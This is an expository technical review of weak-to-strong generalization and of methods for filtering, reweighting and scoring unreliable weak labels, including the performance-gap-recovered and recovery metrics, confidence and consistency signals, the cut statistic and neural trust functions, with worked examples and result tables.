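# Filtering, reweighting and correcting unreliable weak labels before training strong models

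## Weak labels, the errors in them and how recovery is measured

A supervised model learns from labeled examples, such as a film review marked positive or negative, a chess position paired with its best move, or two chatbot answers marked to show which is better. A weak label comes from a source that makes mistakes, such as a small language model, a crude keyword rule or a hurried person. A gold label is one that people trust to be correct, and it usually costs far more. Curating weak labels means trying to find the wrong ones and deal with them before a stronger model trains on them.

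People usually use weak labels to save money, but AI safety adds another reason. Developers steer language models largely by reinforcing the outputs that human evaluators rate highly, which works only while the evaluators can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether such code is safe to run, so human evaluators would be weak supervisors.

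### An experiment with three models

Researchers could not easily study that situation directly in 2023, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of the weak human. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on gold labels, that is, trained it further on one task. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples are the weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels without correcting the errors. This is called naive training. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large pretrained model on gold labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, represents what the large model can do on the task when its labels are right.

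Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. In one of their smaller trials, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to label photographs for a student built on DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6 per cent of images correctly, the student 64.2 per cent, and the same DINO model trained with gold labels 74.9 per cent. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

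The main trials used models from the GPT-4 family. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 text-classification datasets, PGR was above 20 per cent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 per cent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. Reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, gave the poorest result, roughly 10 per cent.

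Those models are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defined PGR in the same way for a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Its baseline methods included plain training on the weak labels, and most of them reached a PGR of only about 0.2. PGR remains a laboratory measure because computing it requires gold labels for the ceiling model and the test set, which developers who need weak supervision usually don't have enough of.

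### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student trained to match its supervisor's labels need not end up as a copy of the supervisor. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, has already given the large model good internal representations of the task. On this account, the weak labels only have to indicate which task the developer has in mind, not teach it.

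Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by repeating the experiment on snapshots saved throughout pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained an output layer on each snapshot with labels from a supervisor of about 1 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Students built on the earliest snapshots (about the first 15 for Pythia) did not beat the supervisor. Students built on later snapshots did, but accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated, which Yao and colleagues attribute to errors in the weak labels. Students also did better when a linear classifier could predict the right answer from the snapshot's activations. Some of this correlation is expected, because the students were themselves linear layers on frozen models, but it fits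 the idea that weak labels draw out what a model already learned in pretraining.

Burns and colleagues caution that their models' pretraining text contained, at least indirectly, human-level work on many of the test tasks, which may have made the right behaviour artificially easy to elicit. The trial with DINO avoids this problem and still gave a clearly positive PGR.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why particular mistakes disappear by looking at the examples similar to each one. Pretraining helps the student but does not by itself explain this. The paper's supervisor is a very coarse rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gives no label. A review that complains of an incredible waste of an evening therefore gets the wrong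 label, but many paraphrases of the same complaint get the right one. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can only reproduce the mistake by also getting the paraphrases wrong, which lowers its accuracy on the weak labels. A student that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on the two words.

The theory turns this into a bound. Take any sizeable set of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, and suppose it makes up a share *s* of all correctly labelled examples. The data have expansion *c* if the neighbours of every such set include more than *c* × *s* of the wrongly labelled examples. For a student that treats neighbours alike, and that fits the weak labels closely enough, the bound within one class is

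true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

where α is the supervisor's error rate on that class. Without any neighbourhood structure the last term would be α in full. Once *c* passes two thirds the term turns negative, and the student's error can fall well below the supervisor's.

On a standard set of film reviews, a student built on sentence embeddings corrected the rule's errors in only one class. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule mislabelled 11 per cent and the student 4 per cent. Among the positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33 per cent and the student 35 per cent. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. Lang and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.85 for the negative class and 0.50 for the positive one, so the theory predicted the difference.

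### Why some of the errors survive

Burns and colleagues argue that naive training on unlimited weak data should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. Real training runs stop well short of that, but they do drift towards it. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then began to fall before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the text tasks. Finding that point requires gold labels, so this is not a usable method.

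How often the student agrees with its supervisor is a more direct sign of copying. A student that copied none of its supervisor's mistakes would agree with it no more often than the supervisor is right. Naively trained students often agreed noticeably more than that. Somewhat surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones.

Relying on this trend would be risky. Pretraining had not prepared these students to imitate small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of the problem by putting the supervisor's answer in every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR under naive training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

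Theorists have proposed several things that could keep a student from fully imitating its supervisor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) list greater capacity in the student, heavier regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated fits) and early stopping, then prove that the student can outperform its supervisor without any of them. In their linear-regression model, student and supervisor have the same capacity and both train until they fit their data exactly, yet the student does better when the number of weak labels lies in an intermediate range. With too few labels it receives too little signal, and with too many it learns the supervisor's noise. Above that range, even discarding weak labels at random would help the student. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) also observed the harmful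 effect of too many labels in language models.

### Random and systematic errors

How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error as well as the number. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the example, while systematic errors occur consistently on a certain kind of case. Burns and colleagues compared the two by flipping just enough gold labels to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. In one version they flipped the labels of randomly chosen examples, and in another those of the longest prompts. The weak labels were equally accurate in both versions, but PGR varied widely depending on which labels they flipped.

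If a supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, four labels in five are still right on every kind of example, so the true answer fits the labels best, and more data makes this clearer. If the errors all fall on the longest prompts, the rule that best fits the labels is "answer correctly, except when the prompt is long", and more data reinforces that rule. In the experiment, students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while students trained on labels with errors on long prompts quickly learned that pattern.

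As Lang and colleagues stress, a real weak model always gives the same input the same label, and no outside process corrupts that label. Its errors are therefore not strictly random, and much of the older theory of noisy labels does not apply. But a regular error that is hard for a given student to reproduce behaves much like noise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the student as inheriting the error components it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest. With labels from an actual weak model, Burns and colleagues often saw the student improve on the supervisor at first and then learn its errors.

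A natural kind of systematic error is for the weak supervisor to label easy examples well and hard ones badly. Hard examples are those on which the supervisor is often wrong or unsure. They make curation difficult because they account for a large share of the wrong labels and are also where the student most needs good ones.

### Filtering, reweighting and relabelling

Training minimises a loss, the sum of penalties for examples where the student's answer differs from the label. Naive training gives every example full weight. Filtering removes examples with doubtful labels, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight. Reweighting keeps every example but gives those with doubtful labels less weight. Relabelling replaces the label, often with the student's own answer.

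Filtering and reweighting both need a reliability score, an estimate of how likely a weak label is to be correct. Because the gold label is missing, the score has to come from something else. In *Trust Functions*, for example, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to produce such scores.

Purity is the share of a filter's kept labels that are correct, and retention is the share of the original pool that the filter keeps. Retention can be very low. One threshold that Uzunoğlu and colleagues calibrated kept 16.1 per cent of the pool.

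Neither purity nor retention shows which cases a filter has removed. For example, a pool of 1,000 weak labels might have 800 on easy cases, of which 760 are right, and 200 on hard cases, of which 80 are right, giving a purity of 84 per cent. A filter that discards every hard case raises purity to 95 per cent and retains 80 per cent of the labels, but it loses 80 correct labels on hard cases and keeps 40 wrong ones on easy cases.

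### Two ratios for measuring recovery

PGR takes the weak supervisor as its starting point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a different ratio, which they call recovery and which starts from the student before any training on the task:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (gold-trained student − untrained student)

Recovery measured from the student's untrained score can differ greatly from PGR, which is measured from the supervisor's score. In the world-knowledge experiments, the supervisor is OLMo2-1B, a small open language model, and scores are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The student, OLMo2-13B, scores 73.8 per cent untrained, 74.7 after naive training on a random selection of the weak labels, and 81.2 after training on gold labels. It therefore gains 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points over its untrained score, a recovery of 12 per cent. The supervisor scores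 43.1, and measured from that baseline the same student gains 31.6 of a possible 38.1 points, a PGR of 83 per cent.

Before it was trained on any weak labels, the student already scored 30.7 points above the supervisor, which would count as a PGR of 81 per cent, so most of that 83 per cent has nothing to do with the labels. The same calculation for the smaller students in the family gives the following results.

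| Student | Untrained | Naive training | Gold labels | Recovery | PGR from a baseline of 43.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 91% | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 48% | 85% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 12% | 83% |

Recovery and PGR are equal for OLMo2-1B because the student and supervisor start as the same model. With larger students, recovery falls sharply while PGR barely changes. Recovery better reflects what training on the labels added, while PGR better reflects how far the finished student outperforms its supervisor. Both ratios become unstable when the gap in the denominator is small.

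The baseline of 43.1 also differs from the one in the original experiment, where the supervisor was trained on gold labels. OLMo2-1B scores 49.6 when trained that way, and using that score as the baseline lowers the largest student's PGR to 79 per cent. This is only a rough equivalent, because a better supervisor would have supplied different labels, which would have changed the student's score.

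Anyone who has all the scores can convert one ratio into the other:

1 − PGR = (1 − recovery) × (gold-trained student − untrained student) / (gold-trained student − weak supervisor)

PGR is higher than recovery if the untrained student beats the supervisor, and lower if the supervisor beats the untrained student. This holds as long as the gold-trained student outscores the supervisor, the untrained student and the student trained on weak labels. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every untrained model scores zero, so the supervisor beats the untrained student and recovery is higher. With a supervisor that scores 28.5 per cent, OLMo2-13B scores 38.3 per cent after naive training and 54.5 per cent after training on gold labels, which gives a recovery of 70 per cent and a PGR of 38 per cent.

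## Estimating the reliability of a label without knowing the right answer

Without gold labels, a reliability score has to come from indirect signs. A supervisor may be unsure of its answer, change it when asked again, or contradict another supervisor, or its label may conflict with the labels of similar examples. Researchers use data with known answers to test how well each sign separates correct labels from wrong ones. Many of these tests measure a model's confidence in its own answers, which are the weak labels when that model is the supervisor.

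### Measuring the quality of a reliability score

A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that about 80 per cent of labels scoring 0.8 are correct. A badly calibrated score can still rank labels well from most to least reliable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) judges scores by ranking alone, partly because models that state their confidence often use the scale badly.

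Three common measures are easiest to understand with a small example. Suppose six of ten weak labels are correct. Five of the ten have a score of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are correct.

AUC, also written AUROC, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six correct and four wrong labels make 24 pairs with one of each. If the correct label scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

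Expected calibration error (ECE) groups labels with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of correct labels. The gaps here are 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.2 (0.6 against 0.4), and their average, weighted by group size, gives an ECE of 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each label's score and the truth, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A label that scores 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average over the ten labels is 0.225.

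| Scores for the two groups | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 for every label | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Changing the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 makes them perfectly calibrated without changing the ranking. Giving every label a score of 0.6 is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing between labels. A developer who keeps the best-scoring half of a pool needs only a good ranking, while one who keeps every label scored above 0.9 also needs calibrated scores.

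Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning for better calibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one confidence score from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar kinds.

### The supervisor's own confidence

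A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but it lowers the score of longer answers. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, while twenty give 0.12. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which gives both answers the same score. In one variant, they put five worked examples in the prompt before computing this average.

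This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Using it requires access to those probabilities, which rules out human supervisors and some commercial models. It can also be misleading when a model can phrase the same answer in several ways, since the probability is spread over all of them.

The start of an answer alone may help estimate its reliability on short factual questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) computed confidence from the first token of a single answer, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of 1,000 questions. The average AUC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for sampling several answers and comparing their meaning, which takes several times as much computation. The method is less suited to a model that reasons at length before answering, because the first token then has little to do with the final answer.

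Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score. This takes one more query. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this self-check with the average token probability on multiple-choice science questions. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the self-check lowered ECE from 0.134 to 0.064 with the standard prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered ECE only from 0.383 to 0.339, so that model's scores were still far too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities.

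The supervisor can also state a confidence with its answer, say 85 out of 100. This adds a few words to the output, and it works for people and for models whose probabilities aren't available. How well it works varies widely. It had the lowest average AUC in *The First Token Knows*, at 0.700. But Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families on trivia questions. These figures are imprecise because the models got only nine and eight of the 100 questions wrong. Del and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.79 on business questions but 0.57 on law, which is not much better than chance.

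The wording of the request for confidence matters too. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. This moved between 4 and 9 per cent of answers across a cut-off of 0.8, so a filter would keep or drop those labels because of the phrasing alone.

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The share of sampled answers that match the most common one is a measure of confidence, often called self-consistency. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak supervisor solve each mathematics problem ten times with written reasoning. The most common final answer became the weak label, with a confidence of 70 per cent if seven of the ten solutions reached it. Labels with higher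 confidence were more often correct.

Generating ten samples takes ten times as much compute as generating one, which is a lot for models that write thousands of words of reasoning per answer. Del and colleagues measured how much the extra samples help, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, self-consistency and the unweighted average of the two.

| Average AUC | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
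|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of both, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining the two signals over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. Del and colleagues attribute this to the signals carrying different information at first, since their rankings of the answers became more alike with more samples. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from combining signals, but stated confidence alone was already close to perfect on their trivia questions, so there was little room to improve.

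Self-consistency is least trustworthy when a model gives the same answer nearly every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On one benchmark, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, at least 80 per cent of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of runs, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those runs. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

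The participants did not record exact model versions, and a few of the benchmark's own answers appear to be wrong. But Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions and again found that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate. A smaller check on Anthropic's models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three tested, but 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

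Written reasoning helped somewhat. With GPT-4.1 mini, 39 per cent of high-agreement answers were wrong when the model answered directly, compared with 28 per cent when it reasoned first.

### Rewording the question and reordering the options

Repeating an identical prompt cannot reveal whether a model's answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Guo and Yang (2024) therefore vary the question in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They shuffle the options in multiple-choice tasks and have GPT-4o rewrite open questions without changing their meaning.

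In their example, five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The answer 2% has a share of 0.2, and 5% and 10% have 0.4 each. Guo and Yang summarise the spread by its entropy, which is

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of each distinct answer. The example gives

−(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.322 + 0.367 + 0.367 = 1.055 nats

with the last digit reflecting rounding. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Five identical answers would give 0 and five different ones would give ln 5, or 1.609, so this supervisor is rather unsure. Entropy describes the question as a whole and does not help choose between 5% and 10%, which are tied. On all four datasets that Guo and Yang tried, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as supervisor, the accuracy of the weak labels fell steadily as entropy rose.

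Shuffling the options matters because models favour some positions. Ding gave GPT-4.1 mini 48 of the science questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The model's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35 per cent of the questions. It also chose option D about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it had chosen the four positions equally often. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order could therefore agree on a letter partly because of its position.

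This method also takes several queries per label, plus the rewriting for open questions. A careless rewrite can change the right answer and make a correct label look unreliable. Human supervisors are more expensive to query repeatedly, and they may remember their earlier answers.

### Comparing two supervisors

If two supervisors label the same example, a developer can trust the labels on which they agree, but how much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a task has two possible answers, each supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64 per cent of examples and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so 94 per cent of the agreed labels are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every example and only 80 per cent of the agreed labels are correct.

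Real models make partly correlated errors, even when different companies build them. On the science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases. Given each model's general preference among the options, chance would produce a match about 31 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 in 10 of 14 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it in 6 of 12, which could be chance. The samples are small, and some matches may come from errors in the benchmark, but the results are evidence against treating two models' errors as independent.

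A second supervisor at least doubles the labelling cost, and a suitable one may not exist. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this signal for general-knowledge questions but not for mathematics, where they had too few weak models to choose from.

### Checking labels with a student trained on other data

The student can also be used to check the weak labels. A developer trains it on part of the weakly labelled pool, has it answer the rest, and treats a weak label as doubtful when the student's answer differs from it.

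The student must not have trained on the labels it checks. A student that has memorised a wrong label will repeat it, so its agreement shows only that training worked. To check a whole pool, the developer can divide it into five parts and train five students. Each student trains on a different four parts and scores the fifth. This requires five training runs, although using a smaller student can reduce the compute they need.

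Even a properly separated student can disagree with a label either because the label is wrong or because the student has not learned that kind of case. Suppose again that a task has two possible answers and that errors are independent, with the supervisor right 80 per cent of the time and the student 90 per cent. Out of 100 examples, they disagree on 18 where the label is wrong and 8 where the student is wrong, so a disagreement usually means the label is wrong.

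On a rare topic, the student might be right only 60 per cent of the time, while the supervisor is still right 80 per cent of the time. In 100 examples, the student would then disagree with 12 wrong labels and 32 correct ones. Dropping every disputed label would remove nearly three correct labels for each wrong one, on the topic where the student has most to learn.

Shi and colleagues similarly keep training and checking separate. They train a student on questions the supervisor answered consistently, then have it answer the questions they set aside, which were often harder or on less common topics. The student's answers must also pass a consistency test, because a student can be unsure of unfamiliar cases too.

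### Comparing a label with those of similar examples

Unlike the signals so far, the next one directly uses the other labels in the pool. If nineteen of the twenty film reviews most similar to a given one are labelled "negative", a "positive" label on that review is suspicious. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) turns this idea into a score with the cut statistic, an older method for finding mislabelled training data.

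1. A pretrained model such as BERT, a language model from 2018, converts each example into a list of numbers called a representation. Similar examples should get similar representations.
2. The method links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours. An example can end up with more than 20 links, because it may also be a near neighbour of others.
3. Each link gets a weight *w* = 1 / (1 + distance), so closer neighbours count for more.
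4. A link counts as cut if the weak labels at its two ends differ. Adding up the weights of an example's cut links gives its total, *J*.
5. The method works out what *J* would be if the labels had nothing to do with content. If *p* is the share of the pool with the same label as this example, the expected total is μ = (1 − *p*) Σ*w*, with variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*) Σ*w*².
6. The final score is *Z* = (*J* − μ) / σ. A low *Z* means that the neighbours agree with the label much more than chance would predict.

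For example, take a review labelled "positive" with 20 neighbours, all at distance 1, so that each link weighs 0.5. If half the pool is labelled positive, μ is 5 and σ is about 1.12. If two neighbours have a different label, *J* is 1 and *Z* is about −3.6, so the review's label counts as reliable. If fifteen do, *J* is 7.5 and *Z* is about 2.2, so it counts as doubtful.

Step 5 matters when one label dominates. If 90 per cent of the pool were positive, two dissenters out of twenty would be the number expected by chance, and *Z* would be 0 instead of −3.6.

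The method needs one pass of the pretrained model over the data and a search for neighbours. It never queries the supervisor again, so the labels can come from a person, a model or a keyword rule. Lang and colleagues tested it on labels from rules, which they combined in five ways. On a set of business reviews, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than entropy did for all five. The difference was largest when they combined the rules by a simple vote, because the vote shares were badly calibrated.

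This method's weakness is that it depends on the representation. On film reviews, the selected labels were far more accurate when Lang and colleagues used a version of BERT already trained to recognise sentiment on other data. Models pretrained on biomedical text also usually did better on biomedical abstracts. If a representation grouped reviews by film genre, a review's neighbours would be little help in judging its sentiment.

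Hard cases cause trouble even with a good representation, because if most weak labels in a region are wrong, the few correct ones get the worst scores. Lang and colleagues give this as a reason not to replace a doubtful label with the majority label of its neighbours. When they tried doing so, it mostly failed to improve the labels.

### Errors that all of these signals miss

All of these signals can miss systematic errors. Suppose a small model always interprets sarcastic praise literally and labels sarcastic reviews positive. The label's probability and the model's stated confidence may both be high. Repeating the query or rewording the review won't change the label as long as the sarcasm remains. A second small model may well make the same mistake.

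Holding data back from the student does not solve this either, because the other four fifths of the pool also contain sarcastic reviews labelled positive, and the student can learn the pattern from those. If the representation groups sarcastic reviews together, their neighbours carry the same wrong label, so the cut statistic scores them as reliable. It would score a sarcastic review as doubtful if the supervisor had labelled it correctly.

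Tests show that real models can be consistently wrong across repeated samples or different prompts. Meyer and colleagues found that all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 per cent of the science questions for every participant who ran them, although each had written a different prompt. Guo and Yang also acknowledge that their scores may fail if a supervisor is consistently wrong.

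Good calibration does not rule out systematic errors, because it describes an average. If 1,000 labels score 0.9 and 900 of them are correct, the score is perfectly calibrated for that group. But the 100 errors could all be sarcastic reviews, with every sarcastic review mislabeled and scored 0.9.

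## Training a model to predict which weak labels are correct

Gold labels from a related dataset can expose some of a supervisor's confident errors. If that dataset includes sarcastic reviews, a classifier can learn that the supervisor's "positive" labels on such reviews are usually wrong, even when the supervisor gives them a high probability. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their version of this classifier a neural trust function. It takes the supervisor's activations as input, which are the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. These activations may contain signs of a mistake that are missing from the answer and its probability.

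### How a neural trust function works

The method needs a source dataset, which has gold labels, and a target pool, which does not.

1. The supervisor answers every question in the source dataset, and the developer marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The developer records the supervisor's last-layer activation at the final token of each answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, this is a list of 1,024 numbers. By that point the supervisor has processed the question, any written reasoning and the answer itself.
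3. A small neural network, the trust function, trains on these lists to predict whether each answer was right. Its output is a score *t* between 0 and 1.
4. The supervisor labels the target pool, and the trust function scores each label from its activation.
5. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

In step 3, the penalty for a score *t* is −ln *t* if the supervisor's answer was right and −ln(1 − *t*) if it was wrong. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one, which pushes the network to give high scores only where the supervisor is usually right.

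Trust functions are much smaller than language models. Most in the paper have four layers of 512 units, while those for mathematics have eight layers of 1,024. The supervisor already computes its activations when it labels the pool, so the main extra computation is running it on the source dataset.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on world knowledge, mathematics and chess. For world knowledge, the source was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the targets were five other multiple-choice benchmarks. In the main mathematics trials, they trained the trust function on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and applied it to the harder Omni-MATH. For chess, they used separate sets of puzzles from the website Lichess as source and target.

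### How accurate the scores are

| Target | Supervisor | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (average of five) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The two mathematics rows have almost the same AUC but very different purity, because purity also depends on how many of the weak labels are correct before filtering. Gemma3-1B solves over 40 per cent of MATH problems, and the filter kept only 500 labels out of about 7,500. Qwen3-1.7B solves roughly a fifth of Omni-MATH at best, and the filter kept 416 labels out of 2,749.

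Those 416 labels are mostly on easy problems. The filter kept 239 of the 335 problems in the easiest band, and about 80 per cent of those labels were correct. In the hardest band it kept 14 of 890, and only 3 of those labels were correct.

The average for world knowledge conceals an even larger difference between benchmarks.

| Target | AUC, OLMo2-1B as supervisor | AUC, Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor |
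|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.781 | 0.851 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.689 | 0.761 |

An AUC of 1.000 on OpenBookQA is hard to believe, because OLMo2-1B answers only a third of that benchmark's test questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong results to the size of the MMLU training set, about 100,000 questions. But MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions. The 100,000 figure matches the size of an auxiliary training file that comes with MMLU and contains questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA.

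If they used that file, the trust function probably trained on gold labels for many of the questions it later scored, and could have memorised which answers were right. SciQ and SocialIQA, the two benchmarks with ordinary scores, are not in the file. Their average AUC, 0.74 for OLMo2-1B and 0.81 for Qwen3-0.6B, is probably a better guide to how well the method works on new questions.

### Results on world knowledge

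Every selection method in the experiment kept the same number of labels, so the students differ only in which labels they trained on. That number was the count of correct weak labels in the target pool, capped at 2,000. Counting them required gold labels, so a developer without gold labels would have to choose a cut-off some other way.

The next table gives the accuracy of the largest student in each family, first over all five benchmarks and then over SciQ and SocialIQA alone.

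| Training labels | OLMo2-13B, all five | OLMo2-13B, two | Qwen3-14B, all five | Qwen3-14B, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 74.4 |
| Random weak labels (naive) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| Highest supervisor confidence | 75.1 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Same, with five examples in the prompt | 77.9 | 79.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 79.1 | 85.1 | 82.8 |
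| Highest score from a public reward model | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 |
| Highest trust score | 80.9 | 80.3 | 87.1 | 84.9 |
| Gold | 81.2 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 84.8 |

On all five benchmarks, OLMo2-13B scored 6.2 points higher with trust filtering than with naive training, almost matching its score with gold labels. Filtering by the supervisor's confidence added only 0.4 points.

About four fifths of that gain comes from OpenBookQA, where naive training cut the student's score from 65.4 to 54.2, while trust filtering raised it to 78.8. The trust function's ranking was also suspiciously perfect on this benchmark.

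The benefit is smaller on SciQ and SocialIQA, where trust filtering beat naive training by 1.1 to 1.5 points for all eight students in the study. It beat confidence measured with five worked examples in the prompt by less than a point for six students, and did worse for the other two. The confidence method needs no labelled source dataset beyond those five examples.

Over all five benchmarks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found no significant difference between trust filtering and gold-label training for five of the eight students. One student did significantly better with trust filtering, and two, including OLMo2-13B, did significantly worse. The tests were one-sided, in the direction of whichever score was higher, so the nominal 5 per cent threshold is effectively closer to 10 per cent. With ordinary two-sided tests, all three differences would narrowly miss significance.

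### Results in mathematics

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student models for mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The student model writes several solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those whose final answer matches the label. They then tested the models on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

| Supervisor | Student | Untrained | Naive | Supervisor confidence | Trust score | Gold |
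|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
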